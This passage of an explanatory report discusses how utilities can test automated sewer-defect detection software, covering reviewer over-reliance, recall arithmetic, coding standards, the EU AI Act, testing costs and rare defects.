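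Sorting and unattended coding can be hard to tell apart in commercial services. ITpipes, an American vendor, says its software sends high-risk or uncertain items to certified experts. If the software classifies a cracked wall as sound with high confidence, an expert may never see the crack. A buyer should therefore ask whether the reviewers watch the whole video or only the parts the software selects.

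Even reviewers who watch all the footage may look less carefully after the software has reported "no defect". In Sandia National Laboratories' *AI’s eyes to help with component inspections*, a staff member describes a system that highlights possible defects for operators and says that "if there's a defect AI misses, the operator will catch it". This expectation is common, but a utility should test whether its reviewers catch the defects the software misses before relying on them to do so.

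An inspector who trusts the software may add little to it. Suppose the software finds 90% of defects, an inspector working alone finds 75%, and their errors are unrelated. Together they would find 97.5%. If the inspector catches only 20% of the defects the software misses because of that trust, the total falls to 92%, two percentage points more than the software finds alone.

To measure how the software's results affect inspectors, a utility can give the same footage to two groups, show the results to only one, and compare how often each group finds the defects that the software missed. No published sewer trial appears to have done this. In the meantime, inspectors can record their own findings before they see the software's, and supervisors can insert known defects into footage marked "no defect" to check whether inspectors still notice them.

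### What laws and professional bodies require

Sewer coding bodies have rules for inspectors, but they do not appear to have published an accuracy test that software must pass. The trade magazine Municipal Sewer & Water (2020) reported in October 2020 that NASSCO and WRc were developing an accuracy rating for automated defect recognition. The rating was still undefined in 2023, and there seems to have been no public announcement since. NASSCO requires a licence from vendors whose software uses its codes, but the licence protects its intellectual property and does not cover accuracy. The uses that its working group supports include a first pass by software, after which an operator corrects wrong codes and adds missing ones.

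In Britain, Water UK's guidance on certificates for inspectors is a recommendation, and water companies may follow other standards. In Germany, the water association DWA offers inspectors a five-day course that leads to a certificate. A utility that wants comparable proof for software has to require it in its own contract.

Such a contract should also cover changes to the codes. A sixth edition of the British manual is in development, and a revision of the European standard EN 13508-2 began on 7 September 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN. Germany also has a new draft rule on optical inspection, part 5 of DWA's *Zustandserfassung und -beurteilung von Entwässerungssystemen außerhalb von Gebäuden* (2025). If a new edition merges two codes or moves a severity boundary, earlier test results for those codes no longer apply.

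The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Their developers have to use suitably representative test data and state the system's accuracy, and the people who oversee the system need to be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity but does not mention wastewater, so it is unclear whether the rules cover a sewer defect detector. A European utility should get legal advice before it leaves coding to software. It should also check when the high-risk rules take effect, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

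The American defence guidebook is advice for military test teams and does not bind utilities. Its points about independent data and suitable measures apply to many kinds of machine learning, including other systems that interpret images. The sewer results cannot show how large the gap between test scores and field performance is for those other systems. In early 2025, the Department of Defense still had no official guidance on how to meet its own rules for approving test data.

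### Cost, rare defects and delay

A small utility may not be able to afford all this testing alone. At 0.25 metres per second, the 35 km of sewer needed to test for porous pipe comes to about 39 hours of video, so three inspectors would spend a total of about 116 hours just watching it, and coding takes longer. Utilities can share much of this work. Seven British water companies have already pooled footage for a public image library, and a similar group could pay for one large hidden test set. Each member would then need only a smaller local test to check whether the results hold in its own pipes.

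Recall is harder to measure for rare defects, because no utility will find 59 collapses in a normal year. The Berlin test pipes contained two breaks or collapses, and finding both would only have shown that a detector's recall was at least 22%. Testers can measure recall on known collapses gathered from many utilities' archives, and measure false alarms on ordinary footage. The measured recall will probably be too high, since archives contain only the defects that somebody noticed. Where even the archives hold too few examples, it is best to report the recall as unknown and keep people looking for that defect.

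If inspectors miss about a quarter of defects now, a utility that spends two years testing a detector misses some damage that even an imperfect detector would have found. This is a good reason to compare the detector with inspectors on the same footage instead of demanding perfection, but a weaker reason to skip the test, because without one the utility does not know whether the detector would find more defects than its inspectors or fewer. The utility can avoid most of the delay by running the detector for a few months without showing inspectors the results, then using it as a second reader. Inspectors still code every pipe throughout, and their work provides the evidence for deciding whether the software can take over more of it.
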